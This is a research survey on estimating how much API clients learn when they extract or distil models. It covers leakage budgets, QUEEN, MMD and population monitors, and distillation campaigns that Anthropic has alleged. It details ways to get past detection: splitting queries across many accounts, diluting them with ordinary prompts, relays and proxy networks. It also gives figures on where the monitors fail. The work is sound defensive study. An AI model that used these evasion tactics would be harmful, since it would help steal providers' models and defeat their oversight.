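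### Adding up budgets that depend on earlier answers

The budget for each answer in this system depends on the client's earlier queries. Research on differential privacy shows that this dependence complicates adding up the leakage across answers.

The simplest way to calculate a limit on the total leakage from several answers is to add their values of ε. For 1,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 each, the sum is 10. A more advanced theorem gives a limit of about 1.6 for the same answers, but with a one in 100,000 chance that the limit fails. This limit is lower because the privacy losses of separate answers vary randomly and partly cancel out.

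*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out that the advanced theorem requires the provider to fix the number of answers and every ε in advance. But API clients look at each answer before deciding whether to continue, which gives them many chances to stop just when the loss happens to be unusually high. The paper defines two tools for this situation. A privacy filter stops the service before the loss exceeds a limit set in advance. A privacy odometer has no limit but gives an upper bound on the loss so far, which has to hold at every moment.

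Simple addition provably works for both filters and odometers, even if each ε depends on earlier answers, but putting the actual ε values into the advanced composition theorem does not. A filter can still match the theorem's bound up to a constant factor. An odometer's bound sometimes has to be slightly looser, because it must hold at all times instead of at one limit.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, later removed the constant factor for filters. Their filter stops before

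√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σ εᵢ²) + ½ Σ εᵢ²

exceeds the budget, where δ is the chance that the limit fails and the sums include the next answer. With a δ of 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 1.57, it allows about 1,000 answers with an ε of 0.01. Simple addition would allow 157.

A leakage budget resembles a filter, and a running total of leakage resembles an odometer. As with filters, the meter should score an answer before releasing it. Otherwise the last answer, or a whole batch, may take the client over the budget. The guarantees of filters and odometers don't apply to the PATE score of Dziedzic and colleagues, whose method leaves the answers unchanged.

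### True answers up to a limit, then false ones

QUEEN, the classifier defence that weights queries by how typical they are, has a sharper cut-off. Chen and colleagues choose the radius r around each recorded query so that a class reaches its threshold t after about N queries, where N is the limit on true answers described earlier:

r = d × √(t/N),

where d is again the average distance of a class's training examples from its centre. With an N of 738 and a threshold of 0.2, r is about 1.6% of d. Since N doesn't guarantee a poor copy, it works as an ordinary cap on dissimilar queries.

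Once a class reaches its threshold, QUEEN gives false probabilities for new typical queries in that class. The falsehoods are meant to make a copy worse. The provider trains several small models on separate parts of its training data, to imitate an extractor's unfinished copy. If y is the original's answer and c is the average answer of these models, QUEEN returns

y_false = 2c − y,

adjusted if necessary so that the probabilities are valid. Suppose the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the imitation copies give it 0.7. QUEEN returns 0.5. A copy at 0.7 that trained on the true answer would move up towards 0.9, but this one moves down by the same amount. If the imitation copies gave "cat" only 0.5, QUEEN would return 0.1, and an honest client would see the wrong label.

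Part of QUEEN's penalty does not depend on accumulated leakage. From the start, QUEEN alters the probabilities it returns for unusual queries, which lie far from the centre of their class. It shifts those probabilities towards the least similar class but stops before the label changes.

Because many labels stay correct, an extractor can ignore the false probabilities and train on the labels alone. In the CIFAR-10 test, a copy trained this way on QUEEN's altered answers was 81.2% accurate, compared with 83.8% for one trained on labels from the unprotected model.

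### What the provider stores for each account

| System | What it stores | How storage grows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | The total score and the number of queries | Stays at two numbers |
| B4B | One bit for each of 4,096 buckets | Stays at 512 bytes |
| QUEEN | Two coordinates for each recorded query | Levels off as classes reach their thresholds |
| Yan and colleagues | Every query and answer | Grows with every query |

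Dziedzic and colleagues describe their storage as a single number, but the server also needs the query count to predict the typical total. Storing every query and answer instead would take 940,000 numbers for an account that sends 20,000 queries with 46 features each. It may also be a problem if the queries are confidential.

The smaller records make it harder for a provider to drop only the old leakage, because a single total doesn't show which part of it is old, and a marked bucket doesn't show when the account first reached it. To do this under B4B, the provider would have to store a date for every bucket, which takes about 16 kilobytes per account at four bytes per date.

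### Whether leakage should expire

Ordinary query caps usually reset each day or month. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) describes such limits as a query budget for each window of time. Resetting the budget makes sense for preventing server overload, since last month's queries put no load on the servers today, but the client still has last month's answers. If copying a model takes 100,000 answers and the budget allows 20,000 a month, a cap that resets monthly only delays the copy by a few months.

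A budget that never resets has the opposite problem if every answer adds to the total, because it eventually cuts off ordinary customers. Suppose a provider of the MNIST classifier sets a lifetime limit of 5,301, the total that Knockoff reached. The standard client, at 0.26 per answer, would reach that limit after about 20,600 queries, which is less than seven months at 100 queries a day.

Coverage is easier to use as a lifetime budget because it levels off. An honest client who keeps working on one task may stay below 30% coverage for years. But this leveling off also makes coverage miss some of what clients learn from later queries.

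The provider could also let the total fade. Suppose it falls by 10% each month and an account adds 50 units a month. The total levels off at 500, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, so a limit above 500 would never stop this account. After five years, the client would have received 3,000 units of leakage, but the meter would show about 500. Like monthly resets, fading totals limit how fast a client learns but not how much. Any rule that lets an honest client continue indefinitely at a steady rate also lets an extractor do so.

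Slowing an extractor down is still worthwhile if the model loses its value in the meantime. A copy that takes three years to build is little threat to a model that the provider replaces after one. Resetting the budget when the provider retires a model therefore makes more sense than resetting it every month. Even then, a full reset is justified only if the old answers reveal little about the new model, which is plausible if the provider has retrained it on different data for a different task, but not if it is a slightly improved version of the old one.

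## Estimating leakage from language model APIs

A leakage budget needs an estimate of leakage, but most existing estimators suit models that pick from a fixed list of labels, and language models write text. Researchers faced an earlier form of this problem with encoders, which return embeddings. Most published work on language models addresses the easier question of whether a client's queries look unusual.

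### Encoders have no labels and no typical client

PATE can't score an encoder's answers, because there are no labels for the teachers to vote on. In their 2022 paper on encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues add that the entropy score, which takes less compute, fails too, because it needs probabilities and the numbers in an embedding aren't probabilities. A provider could calculate the entropy of the input image instead, but the result would be the same however good the encoder was.

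Their proof-of-work system also has to predict a typical honest client's total. With a classifier, the provider can assume that honest queries resemble the training data. But clients use an encoder's embeddings for tasks the provider can't foresee, so Dziedzic and colleagues concluded that any query might be legitimate. The provider could still make every client solve a small puzzle for each query, which would prevent floods of requests but amounts to counting queries.

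The lack of a leakage score matters more here because each answer reveals more about the model than a label would. Dziedzic and colleagues copied the same model once from its embeddings and once from its labels. A classifier built on the copy made from embeddings was 75.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for one built on the copy made from labels.

### What changes when answers are text

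A language model computes a set of probabilities for each word fragment it writes, so a provider can calculate an entropy score. However, the score does not reliably measure how much a student learns. If a client asks for a random first name, entropy is high because the model spreads its probability over thousands of names, but a student learns almost nothing from the answer. A decisive step in a proof can have low entropy and teach a lot. Voting has a similar problem because two teachers can agree completely and still word their answers differently.

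Coverage is the fraction of a space that a client's queries have reached, so measuring it requires a space with defined limits. A decision tree's features have a minimum and a maximum, and an encoder's embeddings at least fall into a fixed number of buckets. A provider can also sort language model prompts into buckets by their embeddings, but one prompt may contain a long document and several questions, all of which the embedding represents as a single point.

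A language model also has many abilities. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes distillers who want a single valuable skill, such as mathematical reasoning, as a particularly relevant threat to APIs. A single percentage for the whole model would hide their progress, so a provider would have to define the abilities and keep a separate total for each.

The hardest problem is that the value of an answer depends on the student model that learns from it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports what a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained from training on the written reasoning of three commercial models. The tests were GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH (competition maths problems).

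| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the reasoning instead of bare answers raised the student's score by about 50 percentage points on the school problems but only 1 to 5 on the competition problems. The student may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic in the school problems and only needed to learn to write out its working. A student may need only about 100 answers to show a skill it already has. The provider doesn't know which student a client is training, so it can't tell whether a given batch of answers will raise the student's score by 50 points or by one.

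### Comparing traffic with normal use

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tests whether a window of recent queries has the same distribution as past queries that the provider believes to be honest. The test uses only the queries, so it doesn't require estimating how much each answer reveals about the model. The window can hold queries from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

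A small language model first turns each query into an embedding. The detector then compares the two collections of embeddings by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For m embeddings x from past traffic and n embeddings y from the window,

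MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. In words, it is the average similarity within past traffic, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

Suppose pairs of past queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If the window holds the same kind of queries, their average similarity to each other and to past queries is also about 0.30, so MMD² is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If an extractor's queries have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other and 0.25 to past queries, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.20.

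The provider sets the threshold without any examples of extraction. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from past traffic, calculates the MMD² of each pair, and uses the value that 95% of them fall below. It then compares each new window with 20 batches of past traffic and averages the results. This averaging reduces false alarms. The detector flagged 5.3% of honest windows when it used a single batch, about as expected with a 95% threshold, and about 1% or less when it used five or more.

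The detector was tested on 14 pairs of extraction and normal queries, in windows of 1,500 queries. Older detectors were adapted to the same conditions. PRADA checks whether the distances between queries look natural, SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries, and the Mahalanobis method measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Caught at 5% extraction queries | At 10% | At 100% |
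|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The formula explains the fall between 10% and 5%. If a share ρ of the window comes from the extractor and the rest is normal, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure extraction traffic. In the example above, it drops from 0.20 to 0.002 at a 10% share and 0.0005 at 5%, where it is hard to distinguish from the random differences between windows of normal traffic. Larger windows reduce those differences. On five of the pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% share when the windows held 100 queries, and 74.4% when they held 1,500.

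The averages also hide large differences between pairs. At a 5% share, the detector caught every window from an attack that wraps exam-style questions in a fixed template. It caught only 4% of windows when the extractor sent text from Wikipedia to a model whose normal queries were questions about encyclopedia passages. Most of the pairs involve a model with one narrow task, such as judging film reviews, for which text from elsewhere stands out, whereas a general-purpose chatbot receives all kinds of text. Only one pair used real chatbot conversations as its normal traffic, and the researchers had restricted those to medical questions.

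Past traffic may also contain extraction queries that the provider never noticed. When these made up 1% of the reference data, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because clean traffic differed from the contaminated reference.

### Unusual traffic and learning are different things

This detector does not measure how much a client learns. MMD² is built from averages, so an account that sends 150,000 queries of one kind gets about the same score as an account that sends 1,500, though it may have learned far more. The detector keeps no running total to compare with a leakage budget. An honest client could score high by writing in a rare language, while an extractor who sends typical questions could score near zero. Khilar acknowledges the same limit in another monitor, which detects a coordinated shift in topics.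 Under that monitor, a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether query detectors hold up when the extractor changes its method. The results were unfavourable, even though Liu also led the work on the MMD detector. One extractor took 1,000 prompts from a fixed pool, of which 80% were real chatbot prompts and the rest came from the training portions of public question sets. The other started with three seed questions and generated 997 more, using templates and follow-ups to the model's answers.

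| Detector | Fixed-pool batches caught | Generated-query batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD caught all of the generated queries and none of the other extractor's, though both came in batches of 50, so the small batch size doesn't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to how an extractor produces its queries. The last column is weak evidence because it covers only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% is a single batch.

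The extractor that MMD missed sometimes learned more than the other, depending on which models were used. With a pair of Llama models as original and student, the copy trained on fixed-pool answers averaged 61.1% on six tests, and the copy trained on generated queries averaged 59.1%. With a pair of Qwen models, the averages were 57.6% and 63.3%, respectively. The detectors examined only the queries, not the models.

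Liu and colleagues also varied the number of answers. The Llama student's average accuracy was 60.7% after 100 fixed-pool answers, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000, so a query count would have risen a hundredfold with almost no change in accuracy. The student was already a capable chatbot and could probably do most of the tasks before it saw any answers.

More answers even made the copy less like the original. A score for how closely the student's replies resembled the original's fell from 0.34 after 1,000 answers to 0.14 after 10,000, and the replies became much more repetitive. The extra answers can't have removed information, since an extractor could have ignored them, so the drop must come from how the student learned. A provider that trained its own student to estimate leakage could have the same problem and wrongly report that a client knew less after receiving more answers.

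### Counting calls and counting prompts

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of extraction from language models usually describe a client by a single number, its query count, and assume that it asks each question once. They instead separate the client's query budget, which is the total number of API calls it can make, from its data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts it has.

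A client may make many more calls than it has prompts, because producing a good prompt takes much more effort than sending it again. A client with 1,000 prompts and 10,000 calls can collect ten answers to each prompt. Language models usually vary their answers, so the client can choose among the ten.

An ordinary query cap limits only the first budget. A coverage meter limits mainly the second, because repeated prompts land in buckets that are already full. The client in this example would have the same coverage as one who asked each question once, despite holding ten times as many answers. A meter for language models would have to track both coverage and the number of answers, and give a repeated prompt less weight than a new one but more than zero. The right weight is an open question and presumably depends on the task.

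Libon and colleagues add an interface profile, which describes what the client can send and what the API returns. For example, it records whether clients receive the probabilities of individual words and whether they see the model's full reasoning or only a summary. These choices change how much one answer reveals, so a score calibrated on one interface would be wrong for another. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something.

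The framework's example is antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's choice of words so that student models learn less from its answers. The original evaluation asked each of 5,231 maths questions once and trained the student on the unedited answers. Tidying the answers before training, with both budgets unchanged, raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure. A provider would likewise underestimate leakage from altered answers if it assumed that clients use them unedited.

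### Whether anyone meters learning

No one appears to have published a working system that estimates how much of a general-purpose language model a client could have distilled through each account. A few systems come close in some respects.

CAP, by Kulkarni, Boenisch and Dziedzic, is the method most similar to B4B, the coverage meter for encoders. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it protects language models adapted to a particular task by altering their answers, taking coverage into account. It cut the accuracy of extractors' copies from 86–94% to 51–53%, while honest clients kept 79–88%. But the coverage score alone was a poor detector, catching 21.4% of extractors and flagging 1.9% of honest clients in a test on text queries.

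Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, comes closest to measuring topic coverage for each account, though only in a simulation of an imaginary provider. One kind of distiller works through a list of topics, and the simulation tracks how much of the list each account has covered. These distillers cover many topics because Lee designed them that way, so the simulation can't show that real ones do. Lee also describes distillers who collect long chains of tool use with queries that hardly vary. Topic coverage would miss them, and tool use is among the abilities that Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories of targeting.

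The simulation also illustrates how hard it would be to check such a meter. Lee trained a detector to separate malicious sessions from honest ones and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have, so a provider relying on those labels might discard a good detector.

A provider could instead use the surrogate method that Kesarwani and colleagues applied to decision trees, and train a student model on the answers each account receives. Researchers already do this to evaluate monitors. Khilar trained a small student on 3,000 queries from each type of simulated campaign and measured its gain on GSM8K, but only after the fact and for a handful of campaigns. A live version would have to retrain students as accounts grew, although a provider could limit it to its largest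 accounts. The provider would also need a test for every ability worth protecting and a guess about the client's student model. That guess can matter a lot, as the reversal between the Llama and Qwen models shows.

The methods that providers have described publicly mostly count queries and identify clients. Libon and colleagues list usage quotas, rate limits, behavioural fingerprinting, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcement of the terms of service. Anthropic reports the size of the MiniMax campaign as over 13 million exchanges, and says it identified the company from request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It also confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. This evidence shows who sent the queries and how many they sent, but includes no estimate of what MiniMax's model learned from the answers.

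## Extraction spread over many accounts

A leakage budget limits one account, but a client can open several. If a useful copy takes a leakage of L and each account can reach B before the provider reacts, the client needs

number of accounts = L / B, rounded up,

and no account ever exceeds its budget. In the tests of Dziedzic and colleagues, the answers that the Knockoff extractor collected from the MNIST classifier had a total score of 5,301. A limit of 2,600 is just enough for the standard client's 10,000 answers, and it would stop a single Knockoff account about halfway. But three accounts could collect all the answers between them. With a limit of 1,000, the extractor would need six accounts, and the standard client would run out after about 3,900 answers.

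So a meter for each account affects how many accounts a client needs, but doesn't cap what the client can learn. Halving B doubles the number of accounts an extractor needs, but it also halves what an honest client can get from one account. A better detector also increases the number needed, because extractors have to keep each account's activity lower. According to Khilar, extractors who adapted to the SEAT detector had to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

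If a copy needs 80% coverage and each account is limited to 30%, the client needs at least three accounts, and more if the accounts' queries overlap, because coverage they share counts only once. Kesarwani and colleagues' joint status measure was an early attempt to calculate the combined coverage of several accounts.

The client also needs more accounts if the provider can tell which ones belong together. If the provider correctly links accounts in groups of g and applies the budget to each group, the client needs g times as many. The provider can link accounts using their queries or other evidence, such as payments, network addresses and the timing of requests.

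### Campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published account numbers for several of the distillation campaigns it alleges. The February report attributed the 16 million exchanges of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, added further campaigns. Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives very different loads:

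| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February report) | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 a day |

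Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day. The average load per account over the whole campaign is unclear, because the figure of 3,500 accounts applies to the peak and one pool alone had nearly 5,000.

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have restricted the average Alibaba account on the busiest day, but not the average account in Moonshot's relay. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The relay accounts were therefore sending real users' requests, at a rate normal for a casual user.

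Several clients can also share one account. Anthropic describes a proxy network, a service that resells access, which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. A developer who buys transcripts needs no accounts, so the provider has no account totals to add up for that developer.

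Accounts may also be cheap. Anthropic says the proxy services open them with false identities and stolen cards, or use stolen API keys. When it banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Khilar reports that the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes campaigns that switch automatically to other routes. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy. A company that relies so heavily on distillation can presumably afford many accounts. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called a similar claim by the White House "pure slander".

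Banning accounts quickly has the same effect as lowering B. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites figures for deployed classifiers that have banned tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of their joining a campaign. At the Alibaba accounts' peak rate, an account banned after two hours would have sent about 70 exchanges, so collecting 16 million would take over 220,000 accounts instead of 24,000. But an extractor could send requests faster before the ban, and the figures cover only accounts that the classifiers recognise.

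### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's study of query monitoring assumes that payment and network data have failed to link the accounts, so the provider has only the queries to work with. Khilar built a population monitor, which looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way.

The data came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and each anonymised IP address was treated as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, and used the last 24 weeks for testing. To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's honest accounts with 50 that worked together. Each sent about as many queries as a typical account, 33 a week on average, so it couldn't be identified by volume.

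Each week, the monitor goes through five steps:

1. It computes an embedding for every query.
2. It condenses each account's embeddings into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that reflects which topics the account keeps returning to.
3. It subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of average queries from the previous four weeks would have, and rescales the result. What remains is the account's deviation, y.
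4. It compares the deviations of all the accounts and picks out a group that deviates in the same direction.
5. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all the scores from past weeks.

The score is log S_broad − log S_fine. S_broad measures how concentrated the group's queries are at the scale of broad topics, relative to independent queries, and S_fine measures the same thing at the scale of near-duplicates. A group scores highly if its queries concentrate on one topic without repeating each other much.

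The fourth step determines how well the monitor works against extractors who mix ordinary prompts into their queries. Khilar's first version multiplied the deviations of each pair of accounts, so large deviations counted for more. Suppose the fingerprints have only two numbers. Two extracting accounts that ask only about maths each deviate by (8, 0), and an honest chemistry student deviates by (0, 10). The pair has a combined strength of 8² + 8² = 128 and the student has 10² = 100, so the monitor picks the pair. If half of the pair's queries are ordinary prompts, each account's deviation shrinks to (4, 0) and their combined strength falls to 32, so the monitor picks the student instead.

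The improved version compares directions only:

similarity(a, b) = y_a·y_b / (|y_a| × |y_b|).

It also ignores each account's similarity to itself and removes any shift common to all accounts that week. In the example, the two extracting accounts have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the student, with or without the ordinary prompts. Khilar calls this hollowed selection because it empties the diagonal of the comparison table.

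Honest accounts can also send similar queries around the same time, such as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems or a company runs its scripts from several accounts. Khilar therefore sets the alarm threshold from whole past weeks. Shuffling queries or accounts between weeks would break up these honest groups and make the threshold too low. A threshold set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, when the target was 1%.

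In the development weeks, the size-based version caught 93% of campaigns that sent generated maths problems and 62% of those with generated coding problems. It caught only 1% of campaigns that sent a broad mix of generated instructions, which resembled ordinary use too closely. Monitors that examined each account separately caught at most 1% of any campaign. The window test of Liu and colleagues caught 60% of the maths campaigns but raised many more false alarms.

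### One test on 17 later weeks

Khilar had chosen many details of the monitor after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make results look too good. So Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar used the preceding 31 weeks only to set thresholds and fit the monitor's other parts.

| Campaign | Size-based | Hollowed | Hollowed, up to 20 groups |
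|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a data set | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three versions had false alarms in about 2% of cases, twice the target. Hollowed selection caught 50% to 57% of the campaigns diluted with ordinary prompts, depending on the random draw. It caught 89% with a different embedding model and 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's moderately active accounts together.

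The last column shows a version that scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The highest score among 20 honest groups is often large, so this version needs a higher threshold, which the diluted campaigns no longer reached.

Adding ordinary prompts to make an extraction campaign look normal may also use up an account's leakage budget. Under a coverage meter such as B4B, varied ordinary prompts fill new buckets, so the account should reach its limit sooner. Nobody appears to have tested a population monitor and a leakage meter together.

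The monitor relies on past weeks being mostly free of extraction. When a simulated campaign grew slowly through the weeks used to set the threshold, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and one of the other versions detected nothing. A longer history doesn't solve this. A 1% threshold is the level that only 1% of past scores exceed, so once more than 1% of the history contains the campaign, the campaign's own scores determine the threshold. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed copy of the reference data alongside the current one.

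### Fifty accounts among thousands

In the main tests, the extractor's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts the monitor examined. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 extractor accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar tried shares between 0.4% and 2.5% and found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the target.

A group of 3,500 accounts would make up more than 2.5% of a service's active accounts only if the service had fewer than 140,000. For a group of 24,000, the service would need to have fewer than 960,000. The largest providers probably have more than 960,000 active accounts.

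The main difficulty was finding the right accounts. As the extractor's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the size-based version went from catching every campaign to catching none. Yet when Khilar told it which accounts to score, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. The version had missed campaigns because honest groups ranked above them. Scoring up to 20 groups found 93–100% of undiluted campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts, but with thresholds set using the test data. With thresholds a provider could set in practice, the false alarm rate was at least 5%.

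A provider that already knows some of a campaign's accounts can find the rest much more easily. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, added the accounts most similar to them, and recovered 96–100% of the campaign from among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. This test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which it normally wouldn't.

### What the students learned

An extractor who avoids detection may still learn very little. Khilar therefore trained small student models on the answers each campaign would have collected, then tested the students on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The results depended on whether the student already had the skill.

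Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already solve about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 maths answers and no more from 900. Mixing in ordinary prompts to evade metering made no measurable difference to the gain. The student model probably only needed to learn the expected form of an answer. When so few answers are enough, the number of accounts hardly matters, because one account can collect 100 answers under almost any budget.

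SmolLM2-360M could solve only 3.5% of the problems, so it had to learn the skill itself. More answers kept helping, and dilution had a clear cost:

| Queries | Gain, maths only | Gain, half ordinary prompts | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points | 24% |

The student learned nothing about maths from the ordinary prompts, so it learned about as much from a diluted campaign as from an undiluted one half the size. An extractor can make up the difference by sending twice as many queries, which requires twice as many accounts if each has a fixed query limit.

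Campaigns that escaped every detector did worse. At 3,000 queries, real users' prompts with extra maths gave a gain of 2.2 points. Maths problems that another model had rewritten to sound like users' messages gave the best result, 4.4 points, or 42% of the undiluted campaign's gain. Most rewrites still didn't look like real messages, so selecting those that did left the equivalent of only 151 distinct problems. A model that writes better might produce many more.

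Khilar also derived how many useful queries a campaign can hide. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries concern the topic the extractor wants. Over n queries, the extractor can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful queries before an ideal monitor with a false alarm rate of α would expect to notice. In WildChat, p was 1.48% for maths. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks would contain about 291 maths queries if it copied ordinary use, and could add about 51 more. Four times as much traffic would only double the 51. However, the ideal monitor knows which accounts to watch, and finding them was the main difficulty in the tests.

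Detection can also come after the extractor has already learned a lot. Hollowed selection typically caught the undiluted campaign in its first week. By then, the campaign had sent enough queries to raise the SmolLM2 student's score by 8.8 points, over half the gain from 10,000 queries.

These learning results are the weakest part of the study. The measured penalty for evading detection rests on one very small student, one test of 400 problems and two training runs. In the campaigns that evaded detection, the student solved between 4 and 18 more problems. The answers came from data sets and old chat logs instead of a live model. WildChat records consumer chats, which may differ from API traffic, and several people can share one IP address. Khilar worked alone but published the code and a record of all 184 predictions made before the experiments, 74 of which failed.

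The 42% figure also doesn't apply to relays. The simulated extractors ran short of prompts that were both useful and natural, but a relay has an endless supply because it forwards its customers' requests. If those requests follow the same pattern as other users' requests, Khilar's upper limit on detection from queries alone applies. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so it is unknown whether real relays' requests match ordinary traffic that closely.

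### Evidence from payments and networks

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. This evidence doesn't depend on what the accounts asked, so it can expose a relay whose queries look ordinary.

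Extractors can hide some of the links between their accounts. Anthropic says that one of Alibaba's pools used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, and it can require a suspicious user to verify their identity. Identity checks make accounts more expensive because stolen card details are no longer enough to get one.

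Once a provider has linked some accounts, it can apply one budget to the group. It can add up per-answer scores across the accounts. For B4B, it could count every bucket that at least one account has filled, so overlapping queries wouldn't count twice. If the provider wrongly links honest clients, for example because they use the same office network, they would have to share a budget.

A different approach is to test pairs of accounts for collusion. Khilar notes that FDINet, the detector that compares a query's features with those of the training data, also does this. Pairwise testing becomes difficult with many accounts. Among 24,000 accounts there are about 288 million pairs, so even a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000 would produce nearly 2,900 false links.

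The signal within each pair also gets weaker as a campaign spreads out. If an extractor divides a fixed set of queries at random among K accounts, the correlation between any two of them is about

(S − 1) / K,

where S again measures how concentrated the pooled queries are. In a controlled test with images, Khilar found values of S between 26 and 30 for simulated attacks. With S = 26, the correlation is 0.5 for 50 accounts but only 0.005 for 5,000. The pooled queries are just as concentrated in both cases, which is why Khilar's monitor looks at whole groups.

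A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by slowing down a group of them in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts become busier in those weeks. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its delayed work to other accounts, but it took twelve weeks and usually also flagged honest teams that did the same.

### The timing of requests

An extractor with many accounts needs a program to decide which account sends the next request. Khilar calls this program a dispatcher and studies how to recognise it from the times at which each request arrived and its answer finished.

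Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. Each worker is a process that sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next request from another account. If each spends 80% of its time waiting for answers, there are never more than eight requests in progress, and the number stays fairly steady. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy. With 40 independent users, the total would vary much more. Khilar measures this with

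R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total. R is 1 for independent accounts. For workers that choose among M accounts at random and are busy a share p of the time, it is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). In the example, that is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.2.

Timing is mainly useful for extending a list of known accounts. A monitor that reads queries may identify only some of a campaign's accounts. In Khilar's development tests, the size-based version identified 12–31% of the accounts, though nearly all of those it identified were correct. Timing can then rank the other accounts by how well their activity fits around that of the known ones.

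Khilar tested this by adding simulated groups to between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts in three hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. The monitor started with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked the rest after 20 minutes. For four common kinds of dispatching, a randomly chosen account from the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 94–100% of the time.

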